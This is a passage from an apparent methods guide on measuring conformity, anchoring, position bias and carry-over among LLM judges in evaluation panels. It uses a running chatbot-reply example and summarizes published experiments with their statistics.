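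Changing the display order leaves the messages themselves unchanged. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) rearranged viewpoints that models had already written independently, and the later ones had more influence, according to Xu and colleagues' summary. This effect runs opposite to the advantage models gained from speaking first. In an ordinary transcript, the first speaker's message also appears first, so the two effects may partly cancel. To separate them, the experimenter can store the finished messages and shuffle only the order in which the prompt displays them.

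Any order the experimenter randomizes should be unrelated to which answer is correct. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) balanced speaking order so that the correct side spoke first in about half of the debates. Verdicts were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the correct side had always spoken first, debate would have looked about 11 percentage points more accurate than it was.

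### A layout for three judges

Suppose the earphone shop has 600 chatbot replies and a panel of judges A, B and C. Before assigning speaking orders, the experimenter collects and stores an isolated verdict from every judge on every reply, each in a fresh context. Each judge then gives an unexposed repeat, a second verdict on each reply, again without seeing the other judges' output. Finally, the panel confers. Three judges can speak in six orders, so each order gets 100 replies.

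| Speaking order | Replies | What B has read before its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 100 | A |
| A, C, B | 100 | A and C |
| B, A, C | 100 | Nothing |
| B, C, A | 100 | Nothing |
| C, A, B | 100 | A and C |
| C, B, A | 100 | C |

This takes nine requests per reply, or 5,400 in total. Each judge speaks first on 200 replies, second on 200 and third on 200, and directly follows each other judge equally often. Larger panels have too many possible orders to run them all (five judges have 120), but a small set of orders called a Williams square can keep the same balance.

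Shuffling the list of replies and dealing it into six groups guarantees equal group sizes, which rolling a die for each reply would not. Dealing separately within each pattern of isolated verdicts, such as "A accepts, B rejects, C accepts", is better still because every order then gets its share of the disagreements. This is safe because the judges gave those verdicts before any exposure.

The requests for different conditions should also alternate in time. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* acknowledges that its first study used a fixed schedule, which left drift over time as a possible explanation for differences between conditions. For a similar reason, it defines a judge as a particular model version together with its prompt template, rubric, sampling settings, the program that reads its output and the software that runs it. If the provider updates the model halfway through the experiment,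 the later results come from a different judge.

Random speaking order determines whether B reads A's verdict, but A's verdict still depends on the reply. Suppose half the replies are good and each judge accepts 80% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. Even if B ignores A, differences in reply quality alone will lead B to accept 68% of the replies that A accepted and 32% of those that A rejected.

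The valid comparison keeps A's isolated verdict fixed. Among replies that A accepted in isolation, the experimenter compares B's verdicts in the order A, B, C with its verdicts in the two orders where B speaks first. Comparing all the orders in which A precedes B with all those in which A follows B would mix the effects of A and C, because B has also read C's verdict in two of the three orders where A precedes B, but in only one of the three where A follows B.

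To randomize the content as well, the experimenter has to choose which verdict B sees. Kapetanovic and colleagues did this with their random prior scores, but they drew every score from below the passing score, so their experiment could measure only the effect of low scores. A panel experiment should show both acceptances and rejections.

A judge may react oddly to an invented verdict that rejects an obviously perfect reply. The experimenter can partly avoid this by asking A about each reply many times in isolation. A will probably give both verdicts on borderline replies, and the experimenter can pick one of the two at random to show B. Every message B sees is then one that A wrote, but the result applies only to borderline replies.

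### Pull, and how noise imitates influence

Counting how often B moves toward A's verdict overstates A's influence, because some of that movement would happen anyway. A better measure is what can be called pull:

pull = B's average movement toward A's verdict when B sees it − B's average movement toward the same verdict in the unexposed repeat

Suppose B's scores for a certain kind of reply vary between 2 and 4, with an average of 3. Take the replies that B happened to score 4 on first reading and that A scored 2. When B rereads them without any message, its scores average 3, because the luck that produced the 4s doesn't repeat. B has moved one point toward A without seeing A's score. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

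Now suppose B's scores average 2.6 after it sees A's score of 2. B's scores moved 1.4 points, but 1 point of that would have happened anyway, so A's influence is 0.4 points. Without the unexposed repeat, an experimenter would overstate A's influence by a factor of 3.5.

For accept-or-reject verdicts on which A and B disagreed, movement is the share of B's verdicts that reverse. If B reverses 30% of them after seeing A's verdict and 18% in the unexposed repeat, the pull is 12 points. The same definition covers verdicts on which A and B agreed, where B can only move away from A. If B reverses 18% of those verdicts in the repeat but only 8% after seeing that A agrees, the pull is 10 points. Experiments that look only at disagreements miss cases like this, where one judge's agreement makes another less likely to change its verdict.

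Psychologists found this problem in their own conformity experiments. In a popular design, people rate the attractiveness of faces, see a made-up group rating after each one, and later rate the faces again. The computer sets the group rating a few points above or below the person's own. Since the scale has a top and a bottom, faces with high first ratings mostly get lower group ratings, and faces with low first ratings mostly get higher ones. When people rate the faces again, their high and low ratings both tend to drift back toward the middle, which looks like conformity.

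Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, repeated this experiment with 13 students and 280 faces but never displayed the group ratings. Using the usual analysis, they still found a significant "conformity" effect (p < .001), which disappeared once they controlled for each face's first rating.

Influence can be real even when noise inflates its measured size. In *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015) randomly assigned 54 students either to see a group's ratings or not to see them. Students' second ratings moved toward the group's in both conditions, but significantly more when they could see the group's ratings. The researchers also argue that using a control group is safer than statistically adjusting for the first rating. If people pay more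 attention to the group after giving an extreme rating, adjusting for extremeness removes some of the real conformity along with the noise.

An AI judge can serve as its own control. The readings with and without the message start from the same stored verdict, so random variation in that verdict affects both equally and cancels out when they are compared.

This matters especially for panels like *CollabEval*, whose judges confer only when their isolated verdicts disagree. Disagreement is more common when a judge's first verdict on a reply was a fluke, and asking that judge again would sometimes correct it without any discussion. A designer who credits every such correction to discussion will overestimate its value.

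The unexposed repeat has to match the panel in everything except the message. If the panel shows B its own first verdict before asking for a new one, the repeat should too. If the panel's prompt says "reconsider your verdict", the repeat should include those words, since they could cause reversals by themselves. A separate, exact repeat of the original request shows how many reversals come from random variation between runs.

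### A ladder of messages

Pull measures the effect of A's whole message. To find out which part mattered, the experimenter can take one stored verdict from B and create several continuations, each adding one part. Suppose B first rejected the chatbot's reply about the earphones.

| Condition | What B reads before judging again | What the difference from the previous row estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No message | A neutral request to judge again | |
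| Unattributed score | "Prior verdict: accept." | Anchoring |
| Attributed verdict | "Judge A's verdict: accept." | Conformity |
| Verdict with reasons | "Judge A's verdict: accept. The customer says the seal is intact." | Persuasion |

Several teams have built parts of this ladder. Kapetanovic and colleagues added a condition between their plain prompt and their prompt with a prior score. This intermediate prompt described the answer as a revision but gave no score. It lets them split the total change into the effect of calling the answer a revision and the effect of the remaining metadata, which includes the score.

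In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave models yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, with an excerpt containing the evidence. They then continued from each first answer in three ways: a neutral request to reconsider, a message that another assistant disagreed, and a message that an assistant specialized in the field disagreed. Even the message without the expert label mentions another assistant, so it corresponds to the attributed verdict in the table. This design measures the effect of the expert label well, but it can't separate the effect of seeing an answer from the effect of knowing that another assistant holds it.

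Guerra and colleagues did include content without a speaker. The models in their experiment reconsidered a question after seeing nothing new, a candidate answer as plain text, or statements from six named people. The last two conditions differ in more than names, because the plain text appeared once, while six people each gave an answer, and in half of the trials one of them had a title such as "team leader". So the researchers added a condition that repeated the plain text six times, and they compared trials with and without a title. They warn that their estimate for attribution still combines the names, the conversational phrasing and the apparent number of speakers.

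The rungs in the table don't separate the effects perfectly either. "Prior verdict" suggests that someone gave a verdict, so the anchoring estimate may include a little conformity. Using one judge, one message and nearly identical wording keeps such unintended differences between rungs small.

If B sees reasons only for acceptances, the experimenter can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the verdict. Tang and Lin had GPT-4o-mini write a short argument for each of the two possible answers to every question, based on the same excerpt. The experimenter can do the same for the shop's replies, then randomly choose whether B sees the argument for accepting or the argument for rejecting.

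### Why a factorial design is safer

A ladder adds the parts in a fixed sequence, and the sequence can affect the conclusion. Suppose B reverses 25% of its rejections after seeing a bare acceptance, 30% if A's name is added, 30% if a reason is added instead, and 55% if both are added.

If an experimenter adds the name and then the reason, the name will appear to add 5 points and the reason 25, but if the reason comes first, the figures are reversed. The order matters because most of the effect appears only when B is shown both. Perhaps a reason influences B more when B is told that a judge gave it.

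A factorial design avoids the problem by running all four combinations: neither the name nor the reason, the name alone, the reason alone, and both. The name alone and the reason alone each raise the reversal rate from 25% to 30%, so if their effects simply added, both together would raise it to 35%. The actual rate with both is 55%, and the 20-point difference is the interaction. With 400 requests split evenly among the four combinations, the average effect of the name comes from comparing the 200 requests that include it with the 200 that don't. The same 400 requests can be regrouped to estimate the average effect of the reason.

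In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) studied teams of models whose answers a judge, a vote or a merging step combined into one. They deliberately varied one factor at a time to get more statistical power for the comparisons they cared about most. That is reasonable when the budget is small, but it left one of their predictions untested. Their theory predicts that the method of combining answers makes no difference when all the team members are the same model. They couldn't check this because they tested only one such team, with one method.

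A full factorial design grows quickly. Two verdicts, three types of source and three types of reason already make 18 combinations. A practical compromise is to cross two levels each of the verdict, the name and the reason, which makes eight combinations, and to leave details such as the judge's title for a later experiment. The unexposed repeat stays outside the grid because its prompt contains no verdict to attribute to anyone.

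### Prompt length and neighboring items

Each step up the ladder makes the prompt longer, and a judge might respond to the extra text. Padding the shorter prompts can even out the length, but the padding could also change the judge's answer. Tang and Lin, for example, padded prompts with sentences such as "Take a moment to consider the excerpt before responding", which is itself an instruction. They also used different amounts of padding in different conditions.

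In their cleanest test, they dropped the padding and gave both sources the same two-sentence argument, so the prompts differed only in the sentence describing the source. In another control, they replaced the expert label with an irrelevant detail of about the same length, which said that someone had consulted the other assistant in a different session that day. A neutral detail is better than padding because it takes up the same place in the message as the detail it replaces. Running the main comparison both with and without padding is also useful, because if the two estimates are close, length is unlikely to explain the result.

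Neighboring items cause a different problem, which statisticians call interference. Randomization gives a simple estimate only if B's verdict on a reply doesn't depend on the conditions assigned to other replies. Suppose B judges 20 replies in one conversation and sees A's verdict on ten of them. B could infer from those verdicts that A is lenient and become more lenient on the other ten replies too. The comparison would then underestimate A's influence, because A would also have influenced the verdicts used as the baseline.

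Averaging over many shuffled batches doesn't fully solve this. Xie and Alanwar found that the majority verdict from 15 random batches still disagreed with the verdict from judging the item alone in 8% to 18% of decisions. Batching can also change a judge's overall standard. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), batching made a small judge more permissive but changed a larger one much less.

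The safest arrangement is one reply per request, in a fresh context with no shared memory. Xie and Alanwar recommend this for ambiguous items and note that caching the unchanging part of the prompt recovers most of the extra cost. If the real panel has to work in batches, the experimenter can assign whole batches to conditions, so that every reply in a batch has the same exposure. The batch then becomes the unit of analysis, so 20 batches of 30 replies count as 20 independent observations.

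### Fixing the hypotheses in advance

An experimenter can try dozens of wordings on a model in an afternoon and report the one that produced an effect. Writing down the plan first prevents this. Zhou and Lin chose their cutoffs for calling a panel risky using only the claims with altered numbers, and froze them on June 9, 2026, before applying them to other kinds of claims. The cutoffs flagged the panel as risky in most of these tests and never on a control set designed to be low-risk.

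A useful plan for the shop would name B as the focal judge, include the exact prompts, and state one main hypothesis. The hypothesis could be that, among replies B rejected in isolation, B will accept more often after "Judge A's verdict: accept" than after "Prior verdict: accept". The plan would also give the number of replies, the smallest difference worth acting on, and a rule for outputs with no readable verdict. That rule matters because longer messages may produce more unreadable outputs, and dropping them would then make the conditions less comparable.

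If the experiment will count harmful and beneficial revisions, the plan should also specify where the correct verdicts come from. The panel's own judges are a poor source. Maryanskyy and colleagues originally used the same judges to select a team's answers and to evaluate the results. When they used judges that had not taken part in the selection, the estimated win rates shrank by 53% to 67%. For the shop, a staff member with the returns policy and the customer's messages could label the replies before any judge sees them.

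Unplanned findings are still worth reporting if they are labeled as unplanned. Maryanskyy and colleagues did this when they noticed that adding a weaker model seemed to improve a team. Confirming that result would require a new set of tasks. Likewise, if the shop's experiment finds that A's name has no effect overall but a large effect on replies about refunds, the next step is to repeat the test on refund replies that weren't in the first experiment.

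## Measuring position bias and carry-over first

Suppose judge B picks the better of two chatbot replies for each of 200 customers. It then picks again after reading judge A's choices, and 35% of its verdicts change. If the second prompt also listed the replies in the opposite order, position bias alone might explain all of these changes, with no influence from A.

Evaluation software often shuffles the answers on every request so that neither one benefits from its position. The order can therefore change by accident between evaluator B's verdict without evaluator A's message and its verdict with it. Even with a fixed order, adding A's message changes what stands next to each answer, which can also matter. Before attributing any change to A, the experimenter should measure how often B's verdicts change when the prompt stays the same and how often they change when only the order does.

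### Repeat the request, then swap the answers

The experimenter first sends B the identical request at least twice, each time in a fresh context. The share of pairs on which two runs disagree measures re-run noise. The next step is to swap the two replies, leave the rest of the prompt alone, and translate each verdict back into the reply it refers to. Suppose B's verdicts in the two orders look like this:

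| B's choices in the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same reply both times | 130 |
| The first slot both times | 50 |
| The second slot both times | 20 |

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the swap changes the winner, here (50 + 20)/200, or 35%. The directional bias is (50 − 20)/200, or 15 percentage points toward the first slot. Across all 400 verdicts, B chose the first slot 230 times (57.5%) and the second 170 times (42.5%), which is the same 15-point gap. The consistent pairs don't affect this gap, since each one adds one choice to each slot.

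If the slot made no difference, each of the 70 flips would be equally likely to favor either slot, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 20 would have a probability of about 0.0004. This calculation is McNemar's test, which ignores the 130 consistent pairs. Those pairs do affect the estimated size of the bias, whose 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 23 percentage points.

Noise alone would split the flips evenly, on average. Suppose B picks reply X over reply Y 70% of the time, whether X comes first or second. B chooses the first slot twice when it picks X with X first and Y with Y first, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. Choosing the second slot twice has the same probability. So if the 70 flips had split 35 to 35, noise could have explained all of them.

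An even split doesn't prove that the flips are noise, however. B might favor the first slot when the replies are short and the second when they are long, and the two biases could cancel. The repeated requests can reveal this. Let p₁ be the probability that B picks a given reply when it stands first, and p₂ the probability when it stands second. If B's runs are independent and it has to pick a winner, then:

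directional bias = average of (p₁ − p₂)

flip rate − re-run disagreement = average of (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose two identical requests disagree 12% of the time, averaged over both orders. The second average is then 0.35 − 0.12 = 0.23. If the first slot had the same 15-point advantage on every pair, the second average would be 0.15², or about 0.02. B's position bias must therefore be much stronger on some pairs than on others. For example, B might always choose the first slot on 38 pairs and always choose the second on 8, with noise producing the other 24 flips, 12 in each direction.

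### How large the effects are

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, took both measurements on four judges, which compared summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles. The researchers had made the summaries nearly equal in length because the longer one won 74% of the time in the first drafts. Each judge saw 1,200 pairs in both orders, once with the article before the summaries and once with the article after them. For 50 of the articles, they also sent each request three times, with the article last.

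| Judge | Article first: chose first slot twice | Article first: chose second slot twice | Article last: chose first slot twice | Article last: chose second slot twice | Verdicts changed on re-run (article last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52% | 1% | 7% | 26% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 17% | 10% | 36% | 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% | 12% | 8% | 40% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19% | 6% | 11% | 12% | 15% |

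The flip rates ranged from 24% to 53%. Noise explains almost none of GPT-4o-mini's flips, but it could explain more than half of GPT-OSS-120b's when the article came last. That judge's flips were split almost evenly between the slots. By the formula above, the roughly 9 points that noise doesn't explain would come from position effects that mostly cancel across pairs.

Moving the article reversed DeepSeek's bias. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. Inserting A's message between the article and the summaries could therefore change B's position bias even if A's opinion has no effect on B. The control prompt should have a neutral message of similar length in the same place, and both prompts should be run with the summaries in both orders.

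The re-run figures also show why experimenters must measure noise separately for each judge. Zarei and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but GPT-5-mini's interface has no temperature setting, and GPT-OSS-120b still samples at random while it reasons. Flip rates were steadier than individual verdicts. GPT-OSS-120b changed 15% of its verdicts between identical runs, but its flip rate stayed between 21% and 26%.

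*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports an average flip rate of 13.6%, but it defines a flip differently, as any verdict that differs from the most common one for that question. For each of 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two answers 50 times. If 14% of verdicts are in the minority, two runs will disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Flip rates also varied widely across questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 28% of questions had rates above 20%.

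Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers across the 50 repeats, so the 13.6% combines re-run noise with position bias. At a temperature of zero, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remainder to small inconsistencies in how the provider's servers run the model. But if those runs also shuffled the answers, position bias could make even a deterministic judge flip. Repeating each order separately would distinguish between these two causes.

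### Allowing ties

A tie option gives a judge that can't tell two answers apart an alternative to choosing by position. When Zarei and colleagues added this option, the judges chose the same slot in both orders less often in seven of the eight combinations. But the share of pairs with any disagreement between the two orders rose in six of the eight. With the article first, GPT-5-mini chose the same slot in both orders on 13% of pairs, down from 27%, but on another 26% it declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other.

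With the article first, adding a tie option to the prompt raised DeepSeek's flip rate from 53% to 70%, even though DeepSeek almost never declared a tie. Offering an option can evidently change a judge's verdicts even when the judge doesn't use it. With the article last, GPT-4o-mini changed 24% of its choices between summaries when the tie option was added, compared with 2% between identical requests. If an experiment compares B's verdicts under two differently worded prompts, any difference may therefore come from the wording rather than from A.

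Verdicts were most consistent when the judge first analyzed each summary on its own, then compared the two on four criteria with ties allowed. This reduced disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65%, compared with judging the same criteria without the analysis or ties. However, the judge now declared a tie in both orders on more than half of the comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders on at most 29%. A judge that always declares a tie would have a flip rate of zero, so an experiment that allows ties should separately report consistent winners, consistent ties, slot-driven reversals and ties in only one order.

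### Separating the slot from the answer

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, use a statistical model that gives each judge a single number for position bias, β. A second number, θ, describes how much the judges prefer answer X to answer Y. The log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that a judge picks X over Y are:

2θ + 2β when X comes first

2θ − 2β when X comes second

If a judge sees the options in only one order, a strong preference for X looks the same as a strong preference for its slot. Running both orders separates the two, because the log-odds of picking X differ by 4β between orders. If a judge picks X 90% of the time when X comes first and 60% when it comes second, the log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, so β is 0.45.

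For judges comparing news summaries, Zhang and colleagues estimated β at −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Negative values favor the second slot. If two summaries are equally good and the judge doesn't declare a tie, these estimates imply odds in favor of the second slot of about 1.2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 110 to 1. In the raw counts, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot twice on 794 pairs and the first slot twice on one pair.

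DeepSeek-V4-Flash is more likely to have a small bias toward the second slot than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They call the model effectively position-invariant because the uncertainty range for its β includes zero, but it chose the second slot twice on 68 pairs and the first slot twice on 38. McNemar's test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.005.

Published estimates of a judge's bias may not apply to a new experiment. GPT-4o-mini favored the second slot in Zhang and colleagues' study and in both of Zarei and colleagues' layouts, but Yagubyan reports that it favored the first on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4o-mini had also written Yagubyan's "answer A", so a preference for its own work may have contributed. Correcting for a bias toward the second slot when the judge favors the first would make the error worse. It is safer to run the swap test on the same kind of items and with the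 same prompt as the main experiment.

Averaging the two orders usually preserves the winner but understates how strongly the judge prefers it. Cai, Fan and colleagues (*DIAL*, 2026) prove this for a model much like the one above, which they fitted to more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges. Suppose that without position bias a judge would pick X 73% of the time (a log-odds of 1). If the first slot adds 2 to the log-odds and the second subtracts 2, the judge picks X 95% of the time in one order and 27% in the other, for an average of 61%. If A's message weakened B's position bias without changing B's underlying preference, B's average would move from 61% toward 73%, and A would appear to have persuaded B that X was better.

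The model that Cai and colleagues use can also estimate the bias without showing any pair twice. If X comes first against Y, Y comes first against Z, and Z comes first against X, adding the three log-odds cancels the differences in quality and leaves three times the advantage of the first slot. Swapping each pair is simpler and relies less on the model, but the cycle is useful for old data in which nobody swapped the answers.

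Position bias can also affect a judge that sees only one answer, because the rubric lists several possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) changed the order of the scores on a five-point rubric so that each score appeared equally often in each place. An unbiased judge would choose each place 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last-listed score 31% of the time and the first-listed 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B favored the first over the last by 28% to 17%. The order of the criteria also mattered. Averaging over a few random orders was usually enough. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten did.

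### Two tests from crossover trials

Carry-over can occur when a judge grades two replies one after the other in the same context. Clinical researchers face a similar problem in crossover trials, where each patient receives two treatments in random order. For yes-or-no outcomes, they can use the Mainland–Gart test to compare the treatments and the Hills–Armitage test to look for carry-over.

Suppose the earphone shop has an old and a new version of its chatbot. B reads both versions' replies to 200 customers and accepts or rejects each reply. For a random half of the customers, B reads the old version's reply first.

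| | Only first accepted | Only second accepted | Both accepted | Both rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old reply first | 14 | 26 | 40 | 20 |
| New reply first | 30 | 10 | 24 | 36 |

The Mainland–Gart test uses the 80 customers for whom B accepted exactly one reply. B accepted only the first reply in 14 of 40 cases (35%) when the old reply came first and in 30 of 40 (75%) when the new reply came first (p < 0.001). A constant advantage for first place would raise both percentages, so it can't explain the difference between them. This is a test of whether one reply is better, allowing for an effect of position, whereas the test of 50 against 20 is for the position effect itself and allows for a difference between the replies.

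The Hills–Armitage test uses the other 120 customers. B accepted both replies in 40 of 60 cases (67%) when the old reply came first and in 24 of 60 (40%) when the new one did (p < 0.01). A constant advantage for first place wouldn't explain this difference either. The full table shows a contrast effect, in which B accepts the old reply 54% of the time when it comes first but only 34% after the new one, while the new reply's rate rises from 54% to 66% when it follows the old one.

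In a medical trial, the Hills–Armitage test often misses carry-over because it compares different patients. An experimenter with an AI judge can test for carry-over better by having the judge grade each reply twice, once alone in a fresh context and once after another reply, and comparing the two verdicts.

### Thirty verdicts in a row

Longer batches need a statistical model that tracks the verdicts from one item to the next. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* fitted one to the Gemini 2.5 Flash verdicts from the previous section and to verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each judge saw the same 30 proposals in the same 200 shuffled orders, giving 6,000 verdicts per judge. Gemini's raw acceptance rate was 73.0% right after a rejection and 66.6% right after an acceptance. Part of this gap could arise because no proposal can follow itself.

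To estimate the carry-over itself, *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* models the log-odds of accepting a proposal as the sum of four terms:

| Term | What it represents | Estimate for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | How acceptable this proposal is to the judge, wherever it appears | One value per proposal |
| Carry-over | A shift that applies if the judge accepted the previous proposal | −0.53 |
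| Cold start | A shift that applies only to the first proposal in the batch | −0.53 |
| Batch leniency | A random shift shared by every proposal in the batch | Variance 0.45 |

The model is a "Markov" model because only the most recent verdicts affect the next one, and a "mixed" model because it combines fixed shifts with a random one. One previous verdict was enough to describe Gemini, but describing each of the other two judges took three, with a separate carry-over term for each verdict.

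If Gemini would accept a proposal 70% of the time after a rejection in an average batch, a carry-over of −0.53 means it would accept the same proposal 58% of the time after an acceptance. This 12-point drop is larger than the raw gap of 6.4 points, partly because the judge is more lenient in some batches than in others. Acceptances tend to follow acceptances in a lenient batch, which hides part of the opposite tendency within each batch. The quality term also adjusts for the fact that a proposal can't follow itself.

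GPT-5.4-mini's leniency varied the most from batch to batch, with a variance of 1.17. A proposal with a 50% chance of approval in an average batch would have about a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient. An experimenter who put all the replies that show A's verdict in one batch and the rest in another could easily mistake a difference of that size for influence.

The cold-start term can also have a large effect. With coefficients estimated from Claude Haiku 4.5, six equally good proposals would have acceptance rates of 91%, 42%, 54%, 51%, 52% and 51%, in the order the judge reads them. The corresponding rates for Gemini were 66% in the first position and about 69% in the others. Each of Gemini's verdicts affected the next, but someone who looked only at its average acceptance rate by position might conclude that order hardly mattered.

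A model with this many parameters could fit the original verdicts without describing the judges well. The researchers therefore collected 100 new batches and did not refit the models. For each judge, they checked how often each combination of two verdicts occurred one, two and three places apart. The models' 95% prediction intervals contained 34 of the 36 observed frequencies. This supports the models for these judges and proposals, though a model for another task may need a different number of previous verdicts or other terms.

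### What a Williams square balances

Shuffling balances the order only on average. In a small experiment, one item may happen to come first several times or to follow the strongest item more often than the others do. A Williams square is a set of orders that prevents both. For four replies, W, X, Y and Z, the four rows below are the orders for four batches:

| First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
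| W | X | Z | Y |
| X | Y | W | Z |
| Y | Z | X | W |
| Z | W | Y | X |

Each reply appears once in each position and comes immediately after every other reply exactly once. With an even number of replies, one square needs as many batches as there are replies. An experimenter who runs several squares should randomly reassign the replies to the letters each time.

The square balances only the immediately preceding item. W is two places before X in one batch and two places before Z in another, but never two places before Y. The square therefore leaves some imbalance for judges like GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose verdicts depended on the previous three.

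The benefit is also modest. In simulations with six items, using Williams squares instead of random orders raised the chance of identifying the best item by 1 to 3 percentage points for a judge modeled on Claude Haiku 4.5. It made no detectable difference for a judge modeled on Gemini, whose average acceptance rates were nearly the same in every position. Since the squares require no extra requests, they are worth using for small sets of items. With 30 items, there is less imbalance to remove because the unusual first position affects only one item in 30.

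### When more shuffling doesn't help

A comparison of two groups of items can be biased even when their order is perfectly balanced, because acceptance rates don't rise linearly with quality. Suppose quality is measured as the log-odds of acceptance, and one chatbot has two replies of quality 1, each with a 73% chance of acceptance. Another has one reply of quality 3 and one of quality −1, with chances of 95% and 27%. Both chatbots have an average quality of 1, but their average acceptance rates are 73% and 61%. Using more random orders would make the estimate of this 12-point gap more precise but wouldn't shrink the gap.

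The researchers simulated the problem with two groups of 15 items that had the same average quality but different spreads. The more varied group had the higher average acceptance rate in 83% of simulations with 30 batches and 98% with 150. A significance test gave a false positive for a difference in quality 18% of the time with 30 batches and 55% with 150. Williams squares didn't help. Estimating each item's quality with the Markov model and then comparing the group averages kept the false positive rate near the intended 5%.

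Whether this counts as a bias depends on what the experimenter wants to know. If the shop cares about how many of a chatbot's replies B will accept, the first chatbot is better by 12 points, and the average acceptance rate is the right measure. The model instead estimates average quality on a scale where a step from 50% to 73% is as large as one from 95% to 98%. The experimenter should choose between the two measures before seeing the results.

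A test on real data shows that the choice can matter, though it is weaker evidence than the simulations. Three judges rated 30 links between statistical terms, half found by one method and half by another. Gemini's average ratings favored one method with great confidence, while an earlier human assessment had favored the other. The model's result for Gemini was inconclusive. However, the human assessment came from the paper that introduced the method it favored, and the two papers share an author.

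An experiment on influence avoids most of this difficulty if B judges the same replies with and without A's message, because the mix of replies is then the same in both conditions. The difficulty returns when the experimenter compares A's influence across kinds of reply. Suppose A's acceptance adds 1 to B's log-odds of accepting every reply. B's acceptance rate would rise by 23 points on refund questions if it started at 50%, but by only 3 points on delivery questions if it started at 95%, even though B gives A's verdict the same weight on both.

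## Testing for anchoring and for the effect of a named source

After measuring how much judge B's verdicts vary with noise, position and carry-over, an experimenter can start showing B what judge A decided. The simplest thing to show is a number. If the experimenter draws that number at random and B's scores still follow it, A's judgment and reasons can't be the cause, because the number reflects neither.

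Suppose B rates the earphone shop's chatbot replies from 1 to 5. For each reply, the experimenter randomly shows B "Prior score: 1" or "Prior score: 5", and also collects a rating with no prior score:

| What B sees | B's average rating |
|---|---|
| No prior score | 3.0 |
| "Prior score: 1" | 2.5 |
| "Prior score: 5" | 3.1 |

Replacing the 1 with a 5 raises B's rating by 0.6, or 0.15 for each point of the prior score. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar ratio from psychology, the anchor index, which is the difference between the median answers divided by the difference between the anchors. The index is 0 when the anchor has no effect and 1 when the answers move as far as the anchor does.

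The condition without a prior score also suggests that seeing any prior score makes B stricter, perhaps because it implies that someone had a reason to check the reply again. Since 1 and 5 are equally far from B's usual 3.0, anchoring of this strength alone would produce ratings of 2.7 and 3.3, but both actual ratings are 0.2 lower. An experimenter who showed only low scores would see a drop of 0.5 and attribute all of it to anchoring, while one who showed only high scores would see a rise of 0.1 and conclude that there was hardly any anchoring.

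The number's apparent relevance also matters. In one test, Huang and colleagues asked models whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then asked how many it has. In another, they put an irrelevant sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. By their criteria, GPT-4o was anchored on 37% of the first kind of question and 13% of the second. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different criteria, and the second relied on the average size of the change in either direction, which includes ordinary variation between runs. Still, "Prior score: 5" looks relevant to a judge, so a test that used an irrelevant number would probably understate its effect.

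Anchors can be too familiar to a model, which may have read about 10 and 65, the numbers from Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) therefore used both that pair and other pairs the same distance apart. On a five-point scale, the experimenter could similarly use 1 and 4 for some replies and 2 and 5 for others.

### Eight judges and twenty texts

Kapetanovic and colleagues simulated a system that sends revised answers back to the judge with the old failing score still in the prompt. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 answers of "competent but not exceptional" quality, five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight judges scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

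Each judge saw every answer in three prompts. The first contained no history, and the second described the answer as a revision. The third added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a random prior score from 0 to just under 4. The researchers repeated every combination 100 times at each of four temperatures, making 192,000 calls in total. The table shows how the results changed from the first prompt to the third.

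| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
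| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

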